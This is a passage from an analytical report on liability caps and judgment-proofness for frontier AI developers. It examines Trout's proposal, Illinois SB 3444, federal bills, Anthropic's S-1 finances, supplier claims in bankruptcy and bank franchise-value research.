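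Some legal costs come out of the same money as compensation. The federal regulations in the eCFR base the shared payments on claims and costs together, excluding some costs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, and the last lawsuits didn't end until 2003.

The limit also excludes the operator's own losses from an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating it. An operator that ruins its reactor also loses the plant's future income, regardless of how much it owes the public.

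### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout's 2024 proposal takes its main features from nuclear law. It would apply to Critical AI Occurrences, Trout's term for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A legislature could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

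Liability would be strict, though a developer could still argue that claimants had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their own losses. Only the developer would be liable, which Trout expected to reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure. Trout did not say whether fines and punitive damages would count towards the cap, or whether a developer could forfeit the cap through its conduct. A legislature would have to settle both questions before anyone could calculate *K*.

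Because insurance would be compulsory, victims could collect up to the cap even if the developer was bankrupt. The developer's own expense would mostly be its premiums, so the cap would deter it only to the extent that those premiums depended on how careful it was. If an insurer could measure care perfectly, a developer that took more care would save as much in premiums as it saved in expected damages, and it would behave as if it could lose the whole of *K*. If every developer paid the same premium, an accident would cost the developer responsible very little, however high the cap.

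Trout accepted that insurers' usual tools, such as pricing by risk and monitoring, do not fully solve this problem, but expected insurers to do more than usual about catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, and without competitors they would have more reason to fund safety research, advise developers and lobby for stricter rules. For risks too large to insure at all, Trout envisaged government reinsurance or a government promise to pay.

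Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. This view rests on one claim, that safety spending is probably inelastic when risks are heavy-tailed. Spending is inelastic if it hardly responds to a change in the amount at stake, and risks are heavy-tailed if rare, enormous events account for much of the expected loss.

Trout's argument assumes that a developer with $200 billion at stake has already bought nearly every safeguard that works. Trout gave no estimate to support that, and offered $200 billion only as an example. The argument needs extra care to achieve little, which is a stronger claim than that developers would spend little on it. If the harm in the previous section's formula for care is raised to $400 billion, a strictly liable developer with $200 billion at stake spends about $600 million a year on care, and one with $400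 billion at stake spends about $740 million. Spending rises by less than a quarter, but the annual chance of an accident halves, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the expected harm falls by $200 million a year. That formula is only an illustration, and real safeguards might run out sooner.

The argument also treats a lower level of activity as a cost. But strict liability is partly meant to discourage the release of models whose expected harm exceeds their benefits. Trout answered that frontier AI may benefit many people besides its developers. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't support any particular figure for the cap.

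Trout's other advice, to set the cap well above what developers could pay, is compatible with this for a developer worth $20 billion but probably conflicts with it for one worth as much as Anthropic.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) contains a threshold shield for developers of frontier models. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026.

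The shield would apply to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would also have to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The second route leaves out many accidents. If a criminal directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid, the developer would probably stay liable under ordinary law. If the model attacked the grid on its own, the shield could apply. A developer would therefore face more liability for some kinds of human misuse than for harm a model caused on its own.

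To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for dangers, what it does about them and how it protects the model from theft, among other things, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer with weak safeguards could keep the shield by describing them and following its own description, unless a court found it reckless. The bill requires the developer to follow the protocol only until release.

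Developers could avoid even these requirements. A developer would not need to publish anything if it could not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. The agency's tests might reveal dangers, but the shield would not depend on the model passing them.

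For harms the shield covers, *K* is therefore zero above the threshold if the developer was merely negligent, and there is no cap if it was reckless. The shield gives a developer a strong reason to complete the paperwork and avoid recklessness, but liability for covered harms gives it no reason to do more. The recklessness condition might stop a developer from deliberately letting an accident grow past $1 billion, but it gives the developer much less reason to invest beforehand in keeping accidents small.

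OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Tying protection to disclosure has some merit. For the largest harms, fear of negligence suits would have given developers less reason to avoid studying their models' dangers, though records of known dangers could still help to prove recklessness.

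Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is close to true for the largest accidents but too broad overall, since the bill would have left developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

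Munis also quoted two law professors who study AI liability. Anat Lior said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for a weak requirement. The bill's text supports his criticism.

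The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's deadline three times, then returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so victims cannot sue a developer for breaking it. That restriction alone is not a liability shield, because a shield takes away claims that victims would otherwise have under ordinary tort law.

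### Federal proposals in December 2026

The debate in Washington is mainly about when developers should be liable, rather than the most they should have to pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But courts have few precedents for deciding how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its model. This shortage of precedents makes the payable share uncertain even where no law limits *K*.

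Several proposals would extend or clarify liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* covers developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. A claimant could hold a developer liable by showing, for example, that it failed to take reasonable care in designing the product.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as creating both civil and criminal liability. Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so such a bill would add to developers' liability only if victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. At a Senate hearing on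 the subject, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, inviting comment before any bill is introduced. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

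The RISE Act, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, would give developers conditional immunity from liability when professionals make errors using AI in their work, except in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. For the claims this immunity covers, the cap *K* would be zero however large the harm.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the bill blocked state tort suits over those risks and gave victims no federal right to sue, it would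 shield developers from tort liability for them without mentioning a cap.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, combines a duty of care with limits on state AI rules. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft may leave substantial room for general state consumer-protection law.

As of December 2026, none of these proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan to pursue AI legislation after they take control in January. The legislation may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report that named no specific bill.

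## Counting the assets a court judgment could reach

After finding *K* in a proposal, a reader needs to estimate *A*, the most that a judgment could take from the developer and its owners. The developer's accounts are the easiest place to start, and they are a better guide than market value to how much victims could collect. Market value also matters because owners could lose future profits, which the accounts leave out.

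### Adjusting a balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a particular day. The difference is its net assets. Creditors of a failed company might get much less than this figure suggests, because accountants value most assets on the assumption that the company will stay in business.

Cash and easily sold securities, such as government bonds, keep nearly all their value when a company fails, but physical assets usually don't. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a forced sale lowers the price further. Some developers also own very little hardware because they rent their computing power. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and OpenAI's was $46 million in the first quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Anthropic has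 since begun buying chips for some data centers, so its creditors may have more hardware to sell in the future.

Intangible assets include software, patents and goodwill, which is the amount a company paid for another business above the value of that business's identifiable assets. Goodwill is usually worth nothing in a liquidation. A developer's trained models may be its most valuable intangible assets, and their value after a disaster would depend on what went wrong. A rival might pay billions for a good model whose owner had released it carelessly. If the model itself had caused the disaster, buyers might not want it, or the government might forbid the sale.

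The next step is to subtract claims that rank ahead of the victims'. A secured lender has a right to particular assets if the borrower doesn't repay, so other creditors get only what remains of those assets after the lender is repaid. US bankruptcy law also gives priority to some other claims, including the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes. Victims normally come after these, alongside suppliers, bondholders and other unsecured creditors. Each of these creditors receives the same fraction of what it is owed, and shareholders get whatever is left. In a liquidation, punitive damages and most fines rank behind ordinary unsecured claims, so a large fine would usually not reduce what victims recover.

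Let *B* be the money left for unsecured creditors, *V* the amount the company owes victims and *U* the amount it owes other unsecured creditors. If *B* is too small to pay everyone, victims receive

*B* × *V* / (*V* + *U*)

These amounts should cover only the legally responsible company, because a judgment against one company in a group does not normally reach the others' assets.

Liability insurance needs separate treatment. It usually pays victims directly rather than going into the pool that all creditors share, so it adds to what they recover. But it reduces what the owners lose. If a developer has insurance of *I* and a liability of *L*, its owners lose

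min(max(*L* − *I*, 0), *A*)

If a developer has $2 billion of insurance, a $10 billion liability costs its owners at most $8 billion. Adding the insurance to *A* would therefore overstate deterrence. Premiums that depend on how careful the developer is can, however, restore some of the incentive to take care.

### When suppliers compete with victims

Long-term computing contracts can greatly reduce what victims recover. Suppose a developer has $36 billion in cash, plus equipment that would sell for $10 billion. It has borrowed $6 billion against the equipment, so $40 billion is left for unsecured creditors. An accident then destroys its business and leaves it owing victims $60 billion.

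The developer has also promised to pay $100 billion for computing power over the next few years. In bankruptcy, it can abandon those contracts, but the suppliers can then claim for their losses. How much they claim depends mainly on whether they can rent the capacity to someone else. The table excludes insurance and the costs of the bankruptcy.

| Suppliers' losses | Paid per dollar owed | Victims receive | Suppliers receive | Owners keep |
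|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 cents | $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $40 billion | 40 cents | $24 billion | $16 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | 25 cents | $15 billion | $25 billion | Nothing |

The suppliers' claims cost the victims up to $25 billion, but the owners lose everything in all three cases. So for this accident, the contracts have little effect on deterrence, even though they greatly affect compensation.

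An AI catastrophe also makes the worst case for victims more likely, because suppliers would struggle to find new customers if others cut back on AI or governments restricted it. US law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on land or buildings to at most three years' worth, but the limit does not cover equipment leases or contracts for cloud services.

Suppose the accident did not destroy the business, and the developer could keep using and paying for its computing power. With a $16 billion cap, it could pay the victims $16 billion and continue operating. The victims would receive slightly more than in the table's last row, but the owners would have much less reason to prevent the accident, because they would keep $24 billion and the business.

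If the accident destroyed the business anyway, the cap would hurt victims badly. They could claim only $16 billion, while suppliers would claim $100 billion, so victims would receive about $5.5 billion.

Computing contracts can also affect how much owners have to lose. If demand for AI fell before any accident, the developer might be committed to paying $40 billion more for computing than it was worth. Suppliers would then have a claim to all the developer's spare money, and its owners would have little left to protect. The commitment might not appear on a balance sheet, which generally leaves out payments for services the supplier has yet to provide.

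### Anthropic's money and its commitments

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must publish before listing their shares. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, a total of $131.7 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) also puts the total at about $131 billion, while Tully gives $122 billion. According to Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at the time.

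The November listing brought in almost as much again. The initial sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for shares sold by existing shareholders. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale.

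Adding the June balance to the company's November proceeds gives about $249 billion, before fees. This is a rough guide to Anthropic's resources. The company may never have held exactly that much, because the sum leaves out everything it earned and spent between July and the listing. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The change in its cash could differ from that loss, partly because Anthropic may also have spent money on equipment or paid suppliers in advance.

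Anthropic's reported debts also need careful interpretation. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came mainly from the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, the right to exchange the notes for shares did too, and accountants recorded the increase as a larger liability, although the company had not spent that money. Mowshowitz considered the notes effectively converted already. Whether they are treated as debt or shares matters in a bankruptcy, because unsecured noteholders would share the assets with victims, while shareholders would be paid only after victims.

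The largest competing claims would probably come from computing suppliers. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases as of September 30, plus those it signed afterward, were worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reported that the payments stretch over the next two decades. About $121.3 billion of the total is for Google's cloud services.

Not all of this would become a claim if Anthropic failed. Tully found seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, and calculated that 70% of that amount, or about $441 billion, was in commitments Anthropic could not cancel. Suppliers could also reduce their losses by finding other customers.

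Suppose an accident destroyed Anthropic's business and left it owing victims $300 billion. If $249 billion were available and victims were the only creditors, they would recover 83% of what they were owed. If suppliers also claimed half of the $441 billion, victims would recover about 48%, or $144 billion. Shareholders would get nothing either way. The assumption that the business is destroyed matters because a company worth well over a trillion dollars could otherwise sell new shares to pay the judgment.

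A smaller judgment could also be dangerous if it left Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers on time. One of its equipment leases requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on other agreements and threaten its access to essential resources. If a judgment set off a chain of defaults, the owners could lose much more than the amount of the judgment.

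### What Anthropic disclosed about insurance

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), so a larger policy might not solve the problem. These warnings suggest that victims should not count on insurance to pay for a catastrophe. They are only weak evidence that one is likely, because companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

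Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI more generally and proposes government measures to develop the market.

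A shortage of insurance hurts victims whose claims exceed the developer's assets, but it may improve deterrence, because owners who can't pass a loss to an insurer have more reason to prevent it.

Anthropic has also promised to cover certain losses for other parties without limit. For example, some of its agreements with outside model evaluators make it liable for specified third-party claims, with no cap. A statute that capped only tort damages might not limit these contractual promises, and Anthropic could then have to pay more than *K*.

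### How the developers compare

The companies that build advanced models differ so much in size that a judgment one could easily pay might bankrupt another. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gave SpaceX's value at its June listing, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) identified SpaceX as the owner of the AI developer xAI. *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (IANS, 2026) gave Anthropic's revenue for 2025.

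The figures in the table are from different dates. The accounting figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are for financial years that ended in 2025. "Cash" includes securities that a company could sell quickly, and a dash marks a figure left out.

| Developer | Cash | Net assets | Annual revenue | Market value or latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127 billion (Dec 2025) | $415 billion (Dec 2025) | $403 billion (2025) | About $3.8 trillion (Dec 2025) |
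| Microsoft | $95 billion (June 2025) | $343 billion (June 2025) | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $3.8 trillion (Nov 2026) |
| Meta | $82 billion (Dec 2025) | $217 billion (Dec 2025) | $201 billion (2025) | About $1.7 trillion (Dec 2025) |
| Anthropic | $132 billion (June 2026, before listing) | — | $4.6 billion (2025) | $1.75 trillion (Nov 2026) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | — | — | — | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) |
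| OpenAI | — | — | About $13 billion (2025) | $852 billion (Mar 2026) |
| Arcee | — | — | — | More than $1 billion (2026) |

Revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than 40 times Anthropic's, yet by June 2026 Anthropic had more cash than Meta. Revenue can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about seven times its total for all of 2025.

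Net assets include data centers and goodwill at values that a forced sale might not achieve. But a healthy company can borrow against future earnings, so it could pay a judgment much larger than its cash. For Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large profits from other businesses, borrowing would probably be more realistic than selling data centers.

OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on March 31, 2026, according to Dina. Victims would therefore have had almost no lenders ahead of them. But OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing, that did not count as debt. If it had failed, the victims could have been competing mainly with its suppliers for whatever money it had.

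### Could a developer survive a $20 billion liability?

In 2025, Trout examined whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof by testing which could survive a $20 billion liability. The paper recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that did not fund the research but could benefit from such a rule. The test is useful despite this possible conflict of interest, as long as the figures are recent.

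Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could each pay $20 billion from their cash. Based on the table, the payment would take about 16% of Alphabet's cash, 21% of Microsoft's and 24% of Meta's.

Anthropic would now pass as well. A $20 billion payment would have taken about 15% of its cash in June 2026, before the listing brought in more, and is only slightly more than its third-quarter operating costs of about $17.5 billion. In the first half of 2025, the same liability would have been about 17 times Anthropic's revenue of $1.16 billion. An assessment based on its finances in mid-2025 would therefore be a poor guide to whether it could pay today.

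SpaceX would probably pass, because $20 billion was only about 1% of its value at its listing. It could raise the money by selling shares unless the accident had destroyed investors' confidence. OpenAI would probably pass for the same reason, although $20 billion is a larger share of its value and its computing commitments could make investors more cautious. Arcee would fail, because the liability would be many times the company's value.

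A developer that passes this test might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A payment of $200 billion, Trout's example of a cap, would exceed the cash held by Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, and would nearly equal Meta's net assets. Anthropic could perhaps pay it from its June cash and November proceeds, but would have only about $49 billion left to meet its computing commitments. All four might raise enough by borrowing or selling shares, so a $200 billion cap might not exceed what the richest developers could pay. For Arcee, even a $2 billion cap would probably make no difference.

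## Adding the share value and future profits the owners would lose

A company's balance sheet mostly records what it already has, but its shareholders also own a claim on its future profits. For a fast-growing AI developer, that claim can be worth several times its cash and equipment. Because shareholders can lose this too, *A* may be far higher than the assets on the balance sheet, and a cap above those assets may still reduce what shareholders lose.

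### How a company pays out of its future

Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash and securities. Just after an accident, its shares would be worth $1 trillion in total if it owed no damages. A court then orders it to pay $600 billion. It can pay $200 billion from its own money and raise the other $400 billion by selling new shares to investors who expect it to recover. The developer is now worth $800 billion, and the new investors own half of it. The old owners are left with $400 billion, so the judgment has cost them the full $600 billion, which is three times the developer's liquid assets.

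If the developer owed $1.5 trillion instead, nobody would buy its shares, because it would owe more than it was worth. It could keep operating in a bankruptcy reorganization, in which creditors often become the new owners. PG&E, the Californian utility, for example, paid wildfire victims partly in its own shares. The developer's old shareholders would lose their entire investment, an outcome called an equity wipe-out.

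The most the owners can lose to a judgment is therefore roughly the company's market value after the accident. That value already accounts for the company's debts, so they don't need to be subtracted again. But the damages investors expect the company to pay would also lower the share price after an accident, so anyone estimating *A* has to add those damages back.

Raising the money may be harder than in this example, because investors who feared further lawsuits might refuse to provide $400 billion, even to a company worth $1 trillion. Suppose the $600 billion judgment then forced the developer into bankruptcy, and so many customers left that the company was worth only $500 billion. The victims would get all $500 billion, and the owners would lose $1 trillion.

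A $300 billion cap that kept this developer out of bankruptcy would save the owners $700 billion. Victims would lose $200 billion of that, and the other $500 billion is value that the bankruptcy would have destroyed. The formula for *R*(*L*) gives a reduction of only $300 billion, so it understates a cap's effect on deterrence when a judgment would also destroy value in this way.

### What a judgment takes and what the accident destroys

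An accident can cause the owners large losses before anyone sues, and a cap on damages doesn't limit those losses. Customers may leave, researchers may resign, and the government may withdraw a license or restrict what the company can sell.

Let *G* be the value that the accident destroys whatever the courts decide. The owners then lose

*G* + min(*L*, *K*, *A*)

where *A* is the value that remains after the accident. If the developer was worth $1.5 trillion beforehand and $1 trillion afterward, *G* is $500 billion and *A* is $1 trillion. It would be a mistake to use $1.5 trillion for *A*, because a court cannot take value that has already gone.

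Suppose the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would leave the developer owing $400 billion. The table shows how much three safeguards would save the owners each year on average under strict liability.

| What the safeguard does | Saving with no cap | Saving with a $16 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of an accident | $450 million | $258 million |
| Reduces the liability to $100 billion | $300 million | Nothing |
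| Reduces the liability to $100 billion and the lost business to $450 billion | $350 million | $50 million |

The prospect of losing the business preserves much of the developer's incentive to prevent accidents. If the developer had only the capped liability to lose, halving the risk would save it $8 million, compared with $200 million without a cap. But the prospect of losing the business gives the developer little reason to contain an accident, unless customers and regulators would react much less harshly to a smaller one. They may not, since a government that would shut a developer down after 10,000 deaths might also do so after 1,000.

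Lost business also has an upper limit, since an accident can't destroy more than the whole company. If the whole company is lost, *A* is zero and a cap makes no difference to the owners. They have a powerful reason to avoid such an accident but no financial reason to reduce the harm it would do.

### What happened when banks had more to lose

The best evidence that owners protect future profits comes from banking. US deposit insurance creates a problem much like being judgment-proof. Insured depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank, and the insurance premium used to be the same for every bank, however risky. The owners kept the profit if a gamble succeeded, but the insurer bore much of the loss if it bankrupted the bank.

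*Deregulation and bank financial policy* (Marcus, 1984) argues that the standard account of this problem left out the value of the charter, or license to operate, that a bank could lose by failing. With that value included, the best policy could be extreme caution for some banks and extreme risk-taking for others.

Economists also use the term franchise value for the worth of the profits a firm expects to earn if it stays in business. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) counts only profits beyond what the firm needs to cover all its costs, including the return its investors require. If a bank's assets would cost $500 million to replace but the market values them at $520 million, its franchise value is $20 million, or 4% of assets.

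*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether growing competition had made bank charters less valuable and so led banks to take more risk. A 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured risk by how much capital banks held and the interest rates they paid on large deposits, and found that banks with less valuable charters took more risk. This could help explain why US bank failures rose to almost 100 a year in the 1980s.

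Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, measuring risk mainly by swings in their share prices. Among banks of similar size in similar local economies, a bank with franchise value equal to 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than one with none.

The safer banks held more capital and spread their lending across more types of loan, but Demsetz and colleagues found no evidence that they moved out of risky lending. An AI developer might likewise protect its future profits by keeping more cash or lobbying for a liability cap, neither of which would make its models safer.

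These comparisons don't prove that franchise value caused the caution. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, pointed out that bad news can both lower a bank's share price and make it more volatile, so a low price and high volatility could occur together even if the bank's managers had changed nothing. The usual measure of franchise value also includes the value of the government's guarantee, which is worth more to a riskier bank. The results of other studies depended on the years they covered.

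Gan's own test used the Texas real estate crash. In 1986 oil prices collapsed and Congress reduced the tax advantages of investing in property, which together ruined the state's real estate market. Texas thrifts, lenders that specialized in home mortgages, lost their current profits, but some still had good prospects. After the crash, thrifts with little franchise value tended to take on more risk, while those with more tended to cut back. Because the thrifts had not caused the crash, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparisons.

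For most banks, gambling was not worthwhile. Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, examined the years 1986 to 1992 with a model in which the owners' gain from taking risk is

chance of failure × (loss passed to the insurer − franchise value)

By one estimate, extra risk began to benefit shareholders only when a bank had about a 17% chance of failing each year. Only about 3% of bank holding companies were that close to failure.

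The same formula gives a less comforting answer for an AI catastrophe. Take the developer with $200 billion in liquid assets, and suppose the rest of its $1 trillion value is franchise value. It is considering a project with a 0.1% annual chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The project would earn $5 billion a year, just enough to cover the expected harm. Its liquid assets would leave $4.8 trillion of the harm unpaid, so the owners' gain is

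0.1% × ($4.8 trillion − $0.8 trillion) = $4 billion a year

The owners would go ahead even with $1 trillion to lose. The share value and future profits at stake give them a reason to keep the company alive, but no reason to take into account the part of any harm that exceeds what the company is worth.

The banking research supports using more than the balance sheet when estimating *A*, but its percentages don't apply to AI developers. Banks had supervisors looking for excessive risk, and banks failed often enough for others to learn from the failures. An AI developer may have to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

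Share prices are also an uncertain guide to how much franchise value a company has. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk*, found that the usual market-based measure was useful for ranking banks by franchise value but poor at measuring the amount. The measure rose during the 1990s even as deregulation continued to erode the value of bank charters.

Estimates of an AI developer's value can differ enormously. Anthropic's opening share price in November valued it at more than $2 trillion, but a month earlier the research firm New Constructs had said it might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A $500 billion liability cap would probably make no difference to the owners if the lower figure were right, but it could save them more than $1 trillion if the higher figure were right.

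High profits can also enable companies to take more risk. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, argued that profitable banks find it easier to borrow, so they can take risks on a larger scale. Their model fits some patterns in bank behavior before the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers with high valuations can similarly raise more money to train and release powerful models. Their owners have more to lose from an accident, but the company may also be able to cause a larger one.

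### When one company's accident damages its rivals

Trout concluded from a review of economic research that markets discipline firms less for harming outsiders than for harming customers. After an accident that mainly hurt outsiders, the larger threat to a developer's business might therefore come from governments and public opinion, which could turn against the whole industry. The backlash to the Three Mile Island accident reduced US nuclear companies' profits and slowed the building of new plants. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident.

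The amount of deterrence a cap removes depends on how much of the responsible company's value survives the disaster. If an AI disaster led to a similar shutdown, a developer worth $1.5 trillion might be worth only $300 billion afterward. *G* would be $1.2 trillion, and no cap could save the owners more than the remaining $300 billion. A cap would then remove less deterrence than the developer's current share price suggests.

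When an accident damages a whole industry, most of the loss falls on companies other than the one that caused it. Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and an accident at one of them halves the value of all five. Together they lose $2.5 trillion, but the owners of the developer that caused the accident lose only $500 billion. Each developer also gains less from being careful, because a rival's mistake could ruin it anyway.

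A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police one another, as US nuclear operators learned to do after Three Mile Island, but it can also give them a reason to keep problems quiet. According to Trout, when the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

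### Trout's case that other problems matter more

Trout argued in 2025 that being judgment-proof is probably not the main reason frontier developers take too little care. The conclusion surprised Trout and went against Trout's earlier work. The standard model, Trout wrote, "completely ignores future profit flows". It also leaves out what a company's leaders care about besides money. Trout guessed that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

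That guess is plausible, but it applies more to cash than to liability. A company worth $1 trillion already has far more than $80 billion to lose, so a rule about how much cash it holds might change very little. The threat of a $500 billion judgment could still matter.

Trout attributes low care to competition. Safety work that makes a product more reliable helps sell it, but work on rare catastrophes offers no dependable advantage over rivals. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing a model. In one survey, 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that competition is the cause, since a judgment-proof developer might also rush its tests.

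A firm's desire to survive can lead it to take more care or less. Trout drew on a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because it doesn't make enough money. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more than the efficient amount of care. If the main threat is low profits, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and the firm may take even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in that position, because falling behind is a more immediate danger to them than a catastrophe.

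Suppose that delaying a model for further testing would cost the $1 trillion developer $200 million. The delay would take 0.05 percentage points off the chance of an accident that destroys the company, but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a rival puts it out of business. On average, the owners would gain $500 million from the lower accident risk and lose $1.2 billion from the cost of the delay and the added risk from the rival, so they would release the model at once.

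Making the company more valuable doesn't solve this problem. If it were worth $2 trillion, the benefit would double to $1 billion, but the cost would rise to $2.2 billion. Society's costs and benefits might be very different. If an accident caused $5 trillion of harm, the testing would be worth $2.5 billion a year, and if a rival took over the company's customers, most of the value the owners lost would go to someone else.

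Trout's argument therefore has two opposite implications for caps. Counting future profits raises *A*, so more caps are low enough to matter. But if the race leads developers to ignore rare liabilities, removing some of those liabilities may change their behavior very little. The formula measures the money a cap saves the owners, so it overstates the change in care if decision-makers don't respond to that money.

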